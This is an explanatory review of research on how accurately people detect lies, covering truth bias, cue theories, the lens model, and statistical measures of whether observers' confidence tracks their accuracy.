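# Confidence and accuracy in judging whether someone is lying

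## How accurate people are at telling lies from truths

People judging whether someone is lying are right only slightly more often than chance, and their confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. Psychologists have studied how well people do this task, called deception detection, since at least the 1940s. Jurors do it when they weigh a witness's testimony, recruiters when a candidate explains a gap in employment, and asylum officials when an applicant describes an escape. Most of them work without instruments and rely on what the person says and how the person behaves.

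### The standard experiment

Almost all of the evidence comes from one kind of experiment. A researcher has speakers, usually students, lie or tell the truth on camera about something such as an opinion they hold or an event they watched. Other people, the observers, watch the clips and judge whether each one is a lie or the truth. Accuracy is the share of these deception judgments that are correct. Since half of the clips are normally lies, an observer who guesses can expect to score 50%. Researchers who study confidence also ask observers, after each judgment, how sure they are that it is correct.

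In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) pooled 206 published and unpublished documents covering 24,483 observers. They left out studies in which observers had training or a polygraph, or already knew the speakers. In a typical experiment, 41 observers saw 16 clips of 52 seconds, each from a different speaker.

The observers were right 54% of the time. They recognised 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies.

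Average accuracy stays close to 54% from study to study. Of the 292 groups of observers who gave lie-or-truth verdicts, fewer than one in seven averaged above 60%, and the best group reached 73%. The extreme results came from small studies, and accuracy in the largest study, with 10,304 judgments, was 54.3%. Bond and DePaulo attribute the occasional score of 70% to chance variation. In 20 comparisons on the same clips, people whose work exposes them to lies (police officers, psychiatrists, auditors and others) showed no clear advantage over other people.

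For someone who has to rely on an observer's verdict, the 54% accuracy rate is more useful than the scale psychologists use to compare findings. The ability to separate lies from truths looks respectable on that scale, where it is larger than about 60% of the effects in social psychology. But the scale divides the ability by the spread among observers, who differ very little from one another, so even a small advantage over guessing produces a large value.

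### Truth bias

The gap between 61% accuracy for truths and 47% for lies comes from truth bias, the tendency to call statements true more often than they are in a typical experiment. It does not mean that people are better at recognizing honesty than lying. On average, the observers in these studies judged about 57% of the clips to be true.

An observer who cannot tell lies from truths will average five out of ten on a set of five true and five false clips, however often they say "true". If they say "true" to six clips at random, they will on average get three of the five truths right (60%) and two of the five lies (40%). A more trusting observer who says "true" to eight at random would average four truths and one lie. Someone who believes everybody scores 100% on truths and zero on lies.

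People detect lies only slightly better than someone guessing with the same bias toward answering "true". If half of 100 clips are lies, a guesser who says "true" 57 times would, on average, get 28 or 29 truths and 21 or 22 lies right. The observers in Bond and DePaulo's compilation got about 31 truths and 24 lies right, roughly two more of each.

Newer experiments also find that people judge truths more accurately than lies, sometimes by a wider margin. In *Autism and detecting verbal truth and lies* (2026), autistic and non-autistic observers made 394 judgments and said "true" in 67% of them. They correctly identified 69% of the truths and 36% of the lies, for an overall accuracy of 52%.

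### Why accuracy is so low

According to an old and popular idea, a liar's body reveals the lie. Freud believed this, and the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen developed it into a theory in 1969. They argued that liars have feelings to hide, often including guilt or fear about the lie itself, and that these feelings leak out in behaviour, least from the face, which people control well, and most from the legs and feet. A cue is a feature of behaviour or speech that people take as a sign of lying or honesty. In *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, the communication researcher Timothy Levine (2022) calls approaches that look for such signs "cue theories".

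*Cues to Deception* (DePaulo, Lindsay and colleagues, 2003) combined 1,338 estimates of 158 cues and found little sign that liars' behaviour strongly leaks their deceit. Liars were somewhat less forthcoming and more tense than truth tellers, and their stories were less compelling, but many of the cues had only a weak link with lying or none that the reviewers could discern. Averting the gaze and fidgeting, the signs that people mention most readily, did not distinguish liars from truth tellers. There is also little support for the prediction that legs and feet reveal more than the face. Observers who saw only a speaker's body were as unsuccessful as those who saw only the face, although only nine groups of observers were tested with the body alone.

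People still believe that liars avoid eye contact. In a survey of 58 countries, avoiding eye contact was the most commonly named sign of lying in 51. This suggests that observers fail because they watch for the wrong signs, and that they would do better if told the right ones. Alternatively, liars may not look much different from people telling the truth.

Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, set these two explanations against each other with a method called the lens model. It measures accuracy as a correlation between the verdicts and the facts, 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection, and splits that correlation into three factors:

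accuracy = predictability of lying × predictability of verdicts × match

.21 = .36 × .63 × .93

The .36 is how well a statistical formula can predict from the cues whether a speaker is lying. The .63 is how well a similar formula can predict from the cues whether observers will judge the speaker to be lying, so it reflects how consistently observers use the cues. The .93 is how closely the two formulas' predictions agree, and it would be low if observers relied on the wrong cues.

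Putting other values into the equation shows that weak cues limit observers' accuracy far more than wrong beliefs do. If the cues observers rely on perfectly matched the cues that signal lying, accuracy would rise only from .21 to .23. If observers stayed the same but lying were as predictable as the things people judge in lens-model studies of other subjects (.80 on average), accuracy would more than double, to .47.

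The .93 should be treated with some caution because Hartwig and Bond calculated it by assuming that whatever the two formulas miss is unrelated. If they instead assume the small correlations found in other fields, the value drops to between .73 and .86, still far above .36. They also had more direct evidence from 25 sets of speakers, for which researchers had measured how strongly each cue went with lying and with the verdict "lie". The cues that went more strongly with lying also tended to go more strongly with the verdict (a correlation of .72).

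People worldwide believe that liars avoid eye contact, but observers do not seem to act on that belief very much. Eye contact correlated only weakly with their verdicts (−.15), whereas an impression of incompetence (.59) or ambivalence (.49) correlated strongly. Observers rely too heavily on cues that point in roughly the right direction. Across 57 cues, the average strength of the correlation was .25 with verdicts and .09 with actual lying.

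In *I Told You So!*, Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) studied beliefs about what liars say and tested whether seeing the speaker matters. Fourteen speakers each described one bad experience that had happened to them and one that had not. The 246 observers first said whether they thought liars show more or less of each of 17 features in what they say, such as detail and contradictions. Each observer then judged eight statements, half of them true, presented as video, sound alone or a transcript.

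On average, the observers had correct beliefs about 5.5 of the 17 features. They recognised 59% of the truths and 38% of the lies, or just under 49% overall, and rated lies and truths almost equally credible on a ten-point scale (6.05 and 5.95). Observers with more correct beliefs rated true statements as slightly more credible (a correlation of .14) but were no better at detecting lies. Knowing about cues therefore helped very little, as one would expect if the cues are weak.

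Seeing the speaker made no difference to accuracy. Observers who watched video correctly judged 58% of truths and 37% of lies, compared with 61% and 39% for those who only listened. This is some evidence that the speakers' nonverbal behaviour did not provide useful clues to lying, at least in 90-second clips about low-stakes events. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that seeing a speaker misleads people, because accuracy was at chance in all three conditions and had little room to fall.

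Levine would give up on cues altogether. His alternative, set out in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, starts from the claim that people believe what they hear, without considering that it might be a lie, unless something triggers suspicion. This works well because most people are honest most of the time, but it also means that liars often go undetected. On this view, truth bias is a sensible habit in daily life and looks like a defect mainly in a laboratory where half the statements are lies.

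Levine also offers an explanation for the errors of suspicious observers. Cues combine to form a person's demeanour, such as seeming nervous or friendly, and for many people demeanour does not match honesty. He gives the example of an honest autistic person who comes across as deceptive. Observers who go by demeanour correctly judge only the speakers whose demeanour matches their honesty, so their accuracy across a mixture of speakers is not far from 50%.

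Levine also objects that the lens model treats cues as independent when they are not. This is a problem for comparisons made one cue at a time, but less so for the three-factor equation, because the formulas behind the .36 and the .63 include several cues at once and so allow for overlap. Despite the dispute, neither side thinks that a speaker's behaviour in a short clip gives an observer much evidence about whether the speaker is lying.

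A harder problem for truth-default theory is that experimenters ask observers outright whether someone is lying, which should switch the default off. Levine accepts this, and argues in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (2021) that without such prompting people would catch almost no lies in real time. Yet truth bias persists despite the prompting. *Response* (Stel and van Dijk, 2021) describes another explanation, proposed by the psychologist Chris Street, that observers with no usable cues make an educated guess based on their knowledge that most communication is honest. Under both accounts, observers in the laboratory should answer "true" more often than "lie". Separating the accounts would require finding out whether people consider that someone might be lying when nobody has raised the possibility.

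### What the laboratory leaves out

Critics have long complained that these experiments are unlike the situations in which lies matter, because the speakers are strangers and many have nothing to lose. Bond and DePaulo could partly test both points. Observers with some earlier exposure to a speaker were 56% accurate, against 52% for those with none. When experimenters varied the speakers' motivation, lies were a little easier to tell from truths if speakers had a reason to succeed, but comparisons across the whole literature did not show this. Those comparisons did show that speakers with a motive to be believed looked less honest, whether or not they were lying. Researchers have also studied murderers' lies and deceit between lovers, and detection rates stay within a few points of 50% for high-stakes lies and for people who know each other well.

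A more serious limit is that laboratory observers must decide on the spot, with no facts to check. When people recall how they discovered a lie outside the laboratory, they usually describe physical evidence or information from a third party that came days or months later. They rarely mention the liar's behaviour at the time. The 54% is therefore people's accuracy when they judge only a brief performance, and an investigator who can check the facts may do much better.

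Experimenters also decide who lies. They get lies from people who would normally avoid lying, and they set the share of lies at one half. That share strongly affects how far a judgment can be trusted. In the laboratory, observers who said "lie" were right 56% of the time. If only one statement in ten were a lie and observers kept their laboratory habits, then out of 100 statements they would catch about five of the ten lies and disbelieve about 35 of the 90 truths. Only one accusation in eight would be correct. Their overall accuracy would still rise to 60%, because there would be more truths to judge correctly. Real observers might well become less suspicious if they knew that lies were rare, but they seldom know how common lies are.

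### Accuracy, bias and confidence

Since accuracy can rise in this way without any gain in skill, a single percentage describes an observer poorly. It helps to measure accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, separately from bias, the tendency to answer "true" or "lie" whatever the facts. Across the groups that Bond and DePaulo compared, the share of "true" verdicts had almost no correlation with accuracy (−.008), so trusting groups were right about as often as suspicious ones, though they made different mistakes.

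Confidence is how sure an observer is that a particular judgment is correct, and it cannot be inferred from the verdicts. Two observers can give the same verdicts on the same ten clips, five of them correct, while one reports being 60% sure and the other 90%. Making speakers harder to understand might lower observers' confidence, their accuracy or the number of "true" verdicts they give, and any one of these can fall without the other two.

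## How to measure whether confidence tracks accuracy

Confidence can track accuracy in three ways, and a study that finds one has not established the others. Confident people may be better at the task than hesitant people. A given person may be right more often when surer, which psychologists call resolution. Stated confidence may also match the success rate, so that judgments made with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, which psychologists call calibration. An employer deciding which of two interviewers to believe needs to know whether more confident people are more accurate. If there is only one interviewer, the employer needs resolution to tell that person's better judgments from their worse ones, and calibration to know how often they are right when they say they are "80% sure".

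To test whether a change in conditions, such as poor sound, shifts confidence and accuracy together, researchers have to compare the average of each between conditions. None of these measures can show whether that happens.

Studies of lie detection have used many different measures of how well confidence tracks accuracy. *The confidence-accuracy relation* (Volz, Reinhard and Müller, 2022) points out that researchers rarely explain why they chose a particular measure.

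### Three observers with equal accuracy

Suppose that Anna, Ben and Clara each judge 100 clips and get 70 right, which is far better than real observers do. Each gets 30 right (60%) of the 50 clips they feel less sure about, and 40 right (80%) of the 50 they feel surer about. They differ only in the numbers they use to report how sure they feel.

| | Confidence when less sure | Confidence when surer | Average confidence | Accuracy | Over-confidence |
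|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% | 70% | 60% | 70% | −10 points |
| Ben | 60% | 80% | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Clara | 70% | 90% | 80% | 70% | +10 points |

Anna, Ben and Clara have the same resolution, but only Ben is calibrated. When they report 70% confidence, Anna is right 80% of the time and Clara 60%. Clara's higher average confidence is no reason to believe her over Anna, but there is good reason to put more trust in Clara's verdicts on the clips she is surer about.

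### Comparing one observer with another

The between-observer correlation is the ordinary correlation, across people, between average confidence and average accuracy. *The Accuracy-Confidence Correlation in the Detection of Deception* reports a much-cited correlation of this kind, .04. For Anna, Ben and Clara the correlation is undefined, because their accuracy does not vary. If one of them judged an extra clip or two correctly by luck, it could take almost any value. Either way, it contains no information about resolution.

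Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989) observed that eyewitness researchers had looked only at differences between witnesses, where confidence rarely explained more than 5% of the variance in accuracy (a correlation of about .22). When each person makes a single judgment, researchers usually correlate confidence with a score of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. According to *Child Witness Expressions of Certainty Are Informative*, this correlation can vary widely even when calibration is perfect, because it depends on how right and wrong judgments are spread across the confidence scale. A perfectly calibrated group produces a correlation of .10 if its ratings are split equally between 60% and 70%, but .58 if they are split equally between 50% and 100%.

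In lie detection, the between-observer correlation is also limited by how little observers differ in accuracy. *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?* analysed more than 45,000 judgments and found that differences between observers accounted for 46% of the variance in confidence but less than 0.01% of the variance in accuracy. If each observer judges 16 clips, differences that small give the accuracy scores a reliability of at most .0016. Except by chance, a score cannot correlate with anything more strongly than the square root of its reliability, so the correlation could not exceed about .04 even if confidence tracked true ability perfectly.

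Small studies can produce large correlations. *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception* reports a correlation of .47 between confidence and accuracy across 22 interviewers. Each had conducted only about four interviews, so one more correct verdict would have raised an interviewer's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about .06 to .74, and luck seems a more likely explanation than a real link of that size.

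### Separating right judgments from wrong ones

Measures of resolution compare an observer's judgments with one another. The most common in research on memory is gamma. To compute it, a researcher pairs each right judgment with each wrong one and counts the pairs in which the right judgment has the higher confidence (concordant) and those in which the wrong judgment does (discordant):

gamma = (concordant − discordant) / (concordant + discordant)

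Anna has 40 × 20 = 800 concordant pairs and 10 × 30 = 300 discordant ones, so her gamma is 500/1,100, or .45. Ben and Clara have the same value. A researcher who calculated a single gamma from all 300 judgments would get only .27, because the observers use the scale differently, and pooling their judgments hides some of each observer's resolution.

Gamma leaves out ties, which in Anna's case are 1,000 of the 2,100 pairs. It also depends on people's general tendency to give high or low ratings, as it did in simulations described by Fleming and Lau (2014) in *How to measure metacognition*. Two groups can therefore differ in gamma even if neither has better insight into its own judgments.

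They prefer the area under the type 2 curve. The type 1 task is to tell lies from truths, and the type 2 task is to tell which of one's own judgments were right. The researcher treats each confidence level in turn as a cut-off, and plots the share of right judgments at or above it against the share of wrong judgments at or above it. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen right judgment has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An area of .5 means no resolution and 1 means perfect resolution. Anna's area is (800 + 500)/2,100, or .62.

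This area may depend on how high someone's ratings are overall, although in theory it should not. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, recoded the ratings in three existing datasets to make people look more or less confident. With the higher ratings, the area was about half a standard deviation larger, and gamma was smaller by a similar amount. Neither of them measures calibration, since both would stay the same if Anna added 20 points to every rating.

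### Checking confidence against the success rate

Measuring calibration requires a confidence scale made of probabilities, because a rating of "5 out of 7" doesn't correspond to any particular success rate. When there are only two verdicts, the scale should start at 50%, because someone less than 50% sure of one verdict should choose the other.

The simplest measure is over-confidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy, but errors in opposite directions cancel out. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) asked 502 people to predict a week of American football games and then estimate how many predictions would prove correct. On average they expected to get 58.7% right and got 60.6%, so over-confidence was only −1.9 points, even though individual estimates were off by an average of 15.7 points. Some of that error is luck, because someone whose true accuracy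 is 60%, and who estimates 60%, would still be off by about ten points on average over 14 games.

The calibration index prevents this cancelling by squaring the errors. The researcher sorts the N judgments by stated confidence. Category j contains nⱼ judgments with a stated confidence of fⱼ, of which a share cⱼ are right. With c for overall accuracy,

calibration: C = (1/N) × Σ nⱼ(fⱼ − cⱼ)²

resolution: R = (1/N) × Σ nⱼ(cⱼ − c)²

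C is 0 for perfect calibration, and a large R is good. Together they make up the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence (as a proportion) and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong):

Brier score = c(1 − c) + C − R

The term c(1 − c) depends only on accuracy and is largest when accuracy is 50%. R is .01 for all three observers, while C is 0 for Ben and .01 for Anna and Clara.

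Fleming and Lau give an example of poor calibration with high resolution. Someone answers 60% of a set of general-knowledge questions correctly, and gives 90% confidence to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one. Her C is .26, which is very poor. Her R is .24, the maximum for that accuracy, because R depends on the success rate in each confidence category and not on how far apart the ratings are. More varied ratings therefore could not have improved her resolution by this formula, although Fleming and Lau remark that they would have.

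Both indices require many judgments. With ten judgments in a category, the success rate will differ from the stated confidence by chance, so even a perfectly calibrated observer who is 70% sure will average a C of about .02, twice what Anna and Clara get for being ten points off. Chance also inflates R. The adjusted normalised discrimination index is a corrected version of R that divides it by c(1 − c) and allows for the number of judgments and categories.

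A court or employer may care about only one kind of verdict. A confidence-accuracy characteristic curve plots the share of accusations that are correct at each confidence level. Researchers developed it for eyewitness line-ups, where it leaves out mistaken choices of "fillers", people known to be innocent, as *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration* explains. In lie detection, the equivalent curve plots only verdicts of "lie". It gives no information about verdicts of "true", and its height depends on the proportion of statements that are lies.

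The choice between a calibration index and a characteristic curve can reverse a conclusion. In *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?*, Rath, Rocha and colleagues (2025) had 347 students compare fingerprints from a crime scene with either a suspect's print alone or the suspect's print among three fillers. When students declared a match, they were overconfident by 28 points with fillers and by less than one point without. But when they were more than 90% sure that the suspect's print matched, they were right 93% of the time with fillers and 75% without. Students often wrongly chose fillers, and these errors count against calibration but do not appear in the characteristic curve.

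### The ceiling that signal detection theory sets

*Confidence Can Be Used to Discriminate Between Accurate and Inaccurate Lie Decisions* points out that, if people can tell lies from truths at all, signal detection theory predicts that their confidence will carry some information about whether they are right. The theory also limits how much information it can carry, and at 54% accuracy that limit is very low.

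Signal detection theory assumes that each clip leaves the observer with some amount of evidence, x, which is higher the more the speaker seems to be lying. Lies and truths both produce a range of values that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the centres of the two curves are a distance d' (d-prime) apart. The observer says "lie" when x exceeds a cut-off. A researcher can work out d' from the verdicts:

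d' = z(share of lies called lies) − z(share of truths called lies)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. The observers in Bond and DePaulo's compilation called 47% of lies and 39% of truths lies, so d' = −0.08 − (−0.28) = 0.20. An unbiased observer, whose cut-off is halfway between the centres, would be right about 54% of the time with the same d' and would need a d' of about 1.05 to be right 70% of the time.

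Now let x be 0 at the midpoint, so that lies centre on d'/2 and truths on −d'/2. At any x, the height of the lie curve divided by the height of the truth curve is

exp(−(x − d'/2)²/2) / exp(−(x + d'/2)²/2) = exp(d'x)

If half of the statements are lies, the chance that this one is a lie is therefore 1/(1 + exp(−d'x)). The same holds in mirror image for truths. So when the evidence lies a distance x from the midpoint, on either side, the verdict has this chance of being right:

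chance of being right = 1/(1 + exp(−d'x))

The best anyone can do is base confidence on how far the evidence is from the midpoint. With a d' of 0.20, a judgment has a 55% chance of being right when the evidence is one standard deviation from the midpoint, and a 60% chance when it is two. The table shows the accuracy of a rater whose confidence follows this distance exactly.

| | 54% accuracy overall (d' = 0.20) | 70% accuracy overall (d' = 1.05) |
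|---|---|---|
| Least confident third | 51% | 56% |
| Middle third | 53% | 69% |
| Most confident third | 57% | 84% |
| Area under type 2 curve | .53 | .67 |

The perfect rater with 54% accuracy is right only 64% of the time, even in the most confident 1% of judgments. For 90% confidence to be justified, the evidence would have to be 11 standard deviations from the midpoint, which practically never happens. With 70% accuracy, it would have to be about two standard deviations away, which happens in roughly 6% of judgments.

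Anna, Ben and Clara are close to perfect raters. Their resolution looks good because their accuracy is 70%. If their accuracy were 54%, with equally good insight they would be right about 52% of the time when less sure and 56% when more sure.

The ceiling depends on the bell curves. Suppose instead that 8% of speakers give themselves away completely and the rest are unreadable. An observer who spots the first group and guesses about the rest will also be 54% accurate, but could be certain, and right, about 8% of the clips. Accuracy in the most confident third would then be 62% instead of 57%. A mixture of this kind would be one possible explanation if a large study found high-confidence judgments to be much more accurate than the table allows.

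### Correcting for the difficulty of the task

Since the ceiling rises with accuracy, an observer will show better resolution on easy clips than on hard ones without having any more insight. Rahnev calculated the size of this effect for 17 measures, using existing data from simple visual tasks such as deciding which of two squares contains more dots. Gamma rose by 2.95 standard deviations between the hardest and the easiest conditions, and the type 2 area rose by 2.29. Psychologists usually call a difference of 0.8 large. So if a researcher finds a smaller type 2 area for lies told through an avatar, the reason may be only that those lies are harder to detect.

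Meta-d' is an attempt to deal with this. It is the d' that a perfect rater would need in order to produce the observer's type 2 curve. Since it has the same units as d', the two can be compared directly, usually as a ratio:

metacognitive efficiency = meta-d' / d'

A meta-d'/d' ratio of 1 means confidence reflects all the evidence behind the verdicts, and .7 means it reflects 70% of it. On its own, meta-d' depends on task difficulty about as strongly as gamma does (2.47 standard deviations), but dividing it by d' largely removes the dependence (−0.18). Subtracting d' from meta-d' works less well because it overcorrects (−0.58).

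The ratio is unreliable at the accuracy typical of lie detection because it divides by d', which is then close to zero. Rahnev advises aiming for a d' above 1, or about 69% accuracy, and excluded anyone below 60% from his own analyses, a cutoff that would exclude the average lie-detection observer. If half of 16 clips are lies, an observer whose true accuracy is 54% will get eight or fewer right nearly half the time, giving a measured d' of zero or below. Even after 400 judgments, the standard error of this observer's d' is about 0.13, while the true value is 0.20.

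When performance is as low as it is in lie detection, Rahnev suggests reporting both an uncorrected measure and a difference measure such as meta-d' minus d'. Task difficulty shifts the two measures in opposite directions, so a result that appears in both is more credible. Meta-d' does not measure calibration.

### Comparing conditions

The most useful figures for testing whether a condition changes confidence and accuracy together are the change in average confidence and the change in average accuracy (or in d', if the condition might also affect truth bias). Calibration can mislead here. Suppose muffled sound lowers average confidence from 75% to 65% but leaves accuracy at 54%. Over-confidence falls from 21 points to 11, which looks like an improvement, even though observers are no better at telling lies from truths or their correct judgments from their incorrect ones.

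Changes in accuracy are also much harder to detect than changes in confidence. If confidence ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, a study with about 250 judgments per condition has an 80% chance of detecting a five-point drop. It would need about 2,450 judgments per condition to have the same chance of detecting a total loss of ability, from 54% accuracy to 50%. A smaller study can easily find that a condition "lowers confidence but not accuracy" simply because it had too few judgments to detect a fall in accuracy. With 500 judgments per condition, the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy extends about six points either way, which is more than the four points between 54% accuracy and guessing.

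### How many judgments and speakers a study needs

Rahnev recommends at least 100 judgments to measure one person's resolution, and ideally 400 to compare people. When he computed the measures from 50 judgments, scores from two sets of the same person's judgments correlated at only .42 on average. Each observer in a typical lie-detection experiment makes 16 judgments, so the experiment can at best estimate the resolution of the whole group, by comparing each observer's more and less confident judgments and then combining the results.

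The number of judgments needed depends on the ceiling. Even if raters' confidence tracked their accuracy perfectly, the most and least confident thirds of judgments would differ in accuracy by only about six points (57% against 51%). An 80% chance of detecting that gap requires about 950 judgments in each third, or 2,850 in all. An analysis that uses every rating would need about 2,200. If overall accuracy were 70%, about 110 would be enough. Real raters are unlikely to be perfect, and a gap half as wide would require four times as many judgments.

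These figures are calculated as if every judgment were independent, but judgments of the same speaker are not independent. In *The Number of Senders and Total Judgments Matter More Than Sample Size*, Levine et al. (2022) used data from 50 people who had each answered eight questions, lying in four of the answers, and had judged one another's answers. They simulated thousands of experiments by sampling from the resulting 19,348 judgments. When 100 observers judged a single speaker, the standard deviation of average accuracy across experiments was 7.7 points. Using 1,000 observers reduced it only to 6.0, while having one observer judge 1,000 speakers reduced it to 2.8.

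Levine et al. conclude that fewer than 200 judgments is clearly too few and advise at least 500. They also recommend at least 20 speakers with 50 observers to keep average accuracy within ten points of its usual level. A ten-point margin is reasonable for a study of accuracy but far too loose for a study of confidence, where the whole effect may be six points.

Using only a few speakers is especially risky in studies of confidence. A speaker who seems shifty can make most observers confident that they are hearing a lie, whether or not they are. With four speakers, one such person could determine whether confident judgments appear more or less accurate than others, however many observers take part. *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?* found, however, that individual messages differed in how easy they were to judge, while speakers overall did not. The same speaker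 could be easy to judge when honest and hard to judge when lying. It therefore helps to use both a lie and a truth from each speaker, though an observer who sees both may start comparing them.

The typical experiment in Bond and DePaulo's compilation yields about 660 judgments. If 50 observers each judged one clip from each of 60 speakers, they would make 3,000 judgments. That would be just enough to detect a perfect rater's resolution, assuming the judgments were independent.

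## What studies have found about confidence and accuracy in lie judgments

Researchers agree that observers who are more confident on average are no more accurate than hesitant ones, or that the difference is too small to matter in practice. They disagree about whether the same observer's confident judgments are more accurate than their hesitant ones.

### Confident people and hesitant people

DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues (1997) combined 18 independent samples in *The Accuracy-Confidence Correlation in the Detection of Deception*. The average correlation between confidence and accuracy was .04, which they could not distinguish from zero. In the wider literature, age, gender, education and experience are no better than confidence at predicting who will be accurate.

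Observers who called more statements true were more confident, whether or not the statements were true. Men were more confident than women, and observers were more confident about speakers they were close to. Little in these findings justifies the extra confidence. In Bond and DePaulo's compilation, for example, observers with some earlier exposure to a speaker were only four percentage points more accurate than those with none.

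People who are more confident in their lie judgments can seem better or worse at detecting lies when they are simply more trusting. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Experiential Criteria for Lie Detection Through a Videotaped Interview* (Curci, Lanciano and colleagues, 2019), 50 Italian volunteers each watched ten interviews about a holiday, some real and some invented. Overall accuracy was 53%. More confident observers were right more often about the truths (a correlation of .30) and less often about the lies (−.32), as would happen if they simply said "true" more often. Over both kinds of statement, the two correlations nearly cancel. A researcher who scored only one kind would therefore find a misleading link between confidence and accuracy, positive for truths and negative for lies.

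Observers who hardly differ in ability would also show a correlation near zero between confidence and accuracy. In *The Dark Triad and the PID-5 Maladaptive Personality Traits*, Wissing and Reinhard (2017) showed 207 people 14 clips of job candidates describing a job that they had or had not held. Average accuracy was 50.4%. The observers' scores had a standard deviation of 11 points, and guessing alone would produce about 12 or 13, so there is no sign that some observers were better than others. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* reports a similar lack of individual differences for statements in both the observers' own language and a foreign one.

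Wissing and Reinhard's observers who scored higher on psychopathy, a personality trait marked by impulsiveness and low empathy, tended to estimate that they had judged more of the clips correctly (a correlation of .20). Their actual accuracy was no higher (a correlation of −.05).

Palo Alto University's *(In)Accuracy of Adults’ Deception Detection in Children Equal to Chance* summarises a meta-analysis by Gongola, Scurich and Quas (2017), who combined 45 experiments with 7,893 adults and 1,858 children aged 3 to 15. The adults recognised 64% of the truths and 47.5% of the lies. Their overall accuracy was 54%, the same as with adult speakers, even though young children are worse at hiding the signs of a lie. An adult who noticed those signs should become both more accurate and more confident, so one might expect a stronger link between the two when adults judge children.

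Gongola and colleagues found a small positive correlation between confidence and accuracy, but called it "meager at best" and advised adults not to rely on it. Differences in the children's ages may have contributed to the correlation. In the five experiments that compared three age groups, adults judged the youngest children more accurately than the oldest. If adults also felt more confident about the youngest, confidence would correlate with accuracy even if they had no idea which of their judgments about four-year-olds were right.

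### The dispute over confident verdicts

An observer who is no better than other people at detecting lies could still know which of their own verdicts to trust. In *Confidence Can Be Used to Discriminate Between Accurate and Inaccurate Lie Decisions*, Smith and Leach (2019) argue that observers do know, and that past researchers missed this because they correlated observers' average confidence with the share of lies they caught. That correlation only compares observers with one another. It also leaves out judgments of true statements, so truth bias can distort it, as Curci and colleagues' results illustrate. Smith and Leach instead used confidence-accuracy characteristic curves and found that high-confidence verdicts were more accurate than low-confidence ones.

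Volz and colleagues re-analysed 12 lie-detection studies with a total of 2,817 observers. They tested for a link between confidence and accuracy using the various measures that earlier researchers had used, and found no link in any of the studies with any measure.

A poor choice of measure therefore cannot be the only reason so many studies have found no relationship between confidence and accuracy. A better explanation may be that some studies gave observers more evidence than others. Smith and Leach's prediction from signal detection theory applies only to the extent that observers can tell lies from truths. The observers in Wissing and Reinhard's experiment could not, as their accuracy was 50.4%. Reinhard is also an author of the re-analysis. If most of the 12 studies used clips that revealed as little, signal detection theory predicts what Volz and colleagues found.

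Small samples alone would probably not explain the 12 null results. The studies had about 235 observers each on average. If each observer judged 14 clips, as Wissing and Reinhard's did, that makes about 3,300 judgments per study. With the usual 54% accuracy, a study of that size would have about a 93% chance of detecting a link as strong as signal detection theory allows, and a 40% chance of detecting one half as strong. All 12 studies would miss the weaker link only about once in 500 times. But suppose that accuracy was 52%. Each study would then have only a 14% chance of detecting a half-strength link, and all 12 would miss it about one time in six. (These figures treat the judgments as independent. Observers usually judge the same few speakers, which makes misses more likely.)

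The type of verdict may also matter. In lie detection, a characteristic curve covers only "lie" verdicts, while most other measures combine "lie" and "true" verdicts. Combining them slightly lowers the accuracy of confident verdicts relative to hesitant ones, because people who say "true" more often tend to be more confident, and "true" verdicts in Bond and DePaulo's compilation were right about one percentage point less often than "lie" verdicts. If 65% of confident verdicts and 50% of hesitant ones were "true", the confident verdicts would lose only about 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. By comparison, a perfect rater's most and least confident thirds differ by about six points.

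The type of verdict would matter much more if Levine's truth-default theory is right and people often say "true" without weighing any evidence. Confidence in such a verdict would carry no information about its accuracy, whereas an accusation would at least reflect something the observer had noticed. More than half of all verdicts are "true", so combining the two types could hide a real link between confidence and accuracy in accusations. Researchers could test this by plotting accuracy against confidence separately for each type of verdict from the same observers.

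Confident verdicts could also be much more accurate than average if about 8% of speakers gave themselves away completely and the rest were unreadable. *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?* provides some evidence against this. Differences between messages explained 21% of the variance in accuracy, but 16.8 of those 21 points came from whether the message was a truth or a lie, which leaves about 4%. A rough calculation suggests that if 8% of messages were completely transparent, they would account for about 7% of the variance. A smaller share of transparent speakers is still possible.

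Sporer and Ulatowska (2021), in *Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection*, accept that confidence can help separate right verdicts from wrong ones, but ask researchers to report how many verdicts fall at each level of confidence. If observers were right 80% of the time when they felt certain, but felt certain about only one clip in a hundred, the finding would be true but almost useless. Even if Smith and Leach are right about typical observers, who are 54% accurate, the theory they rely on implies that no more than about 57% of the most confident third of verdicts would be correct.

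### Studies that found a link

The best candidate for a link between confidence and accuracy comes from an experiment in which observers were unusually accurate. Sweeney and Ceci (2014), in *Deception detection, transmission, and modality in age and sex*, set up a situation in which volunteers might lie without being asked to. A research assistant interviewed the volunteers, let them know how badly she or he needed the job, and then deliberately made three mistakes. A supervisor came in and said that she would hire the assistant only if there had been no more than two mistakes. Some volunteers lied to protect the assistant.

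Sweeney and Ceci then showed 24 clips of these volunteers, half of them lying, to 84 students and 77 older adults. A third of the clips had picture and sound, a third had only sound and a third were silent. Accuracy was 68% with picture and sound, 64% with sound alone and 54% for the silent clips.

Observers rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and each extra point multiplied the odds of being right by about 1.33. Average accuracy was about 62%, so observers were right roughly 59% of the time when they gave a 3 and 71% when they gave a 5. This is fairly close to the best possible, since a perfect rater with the same overall accuracy would be right 53% of the time in the least confident third of judgments and 72% in the most confident third.

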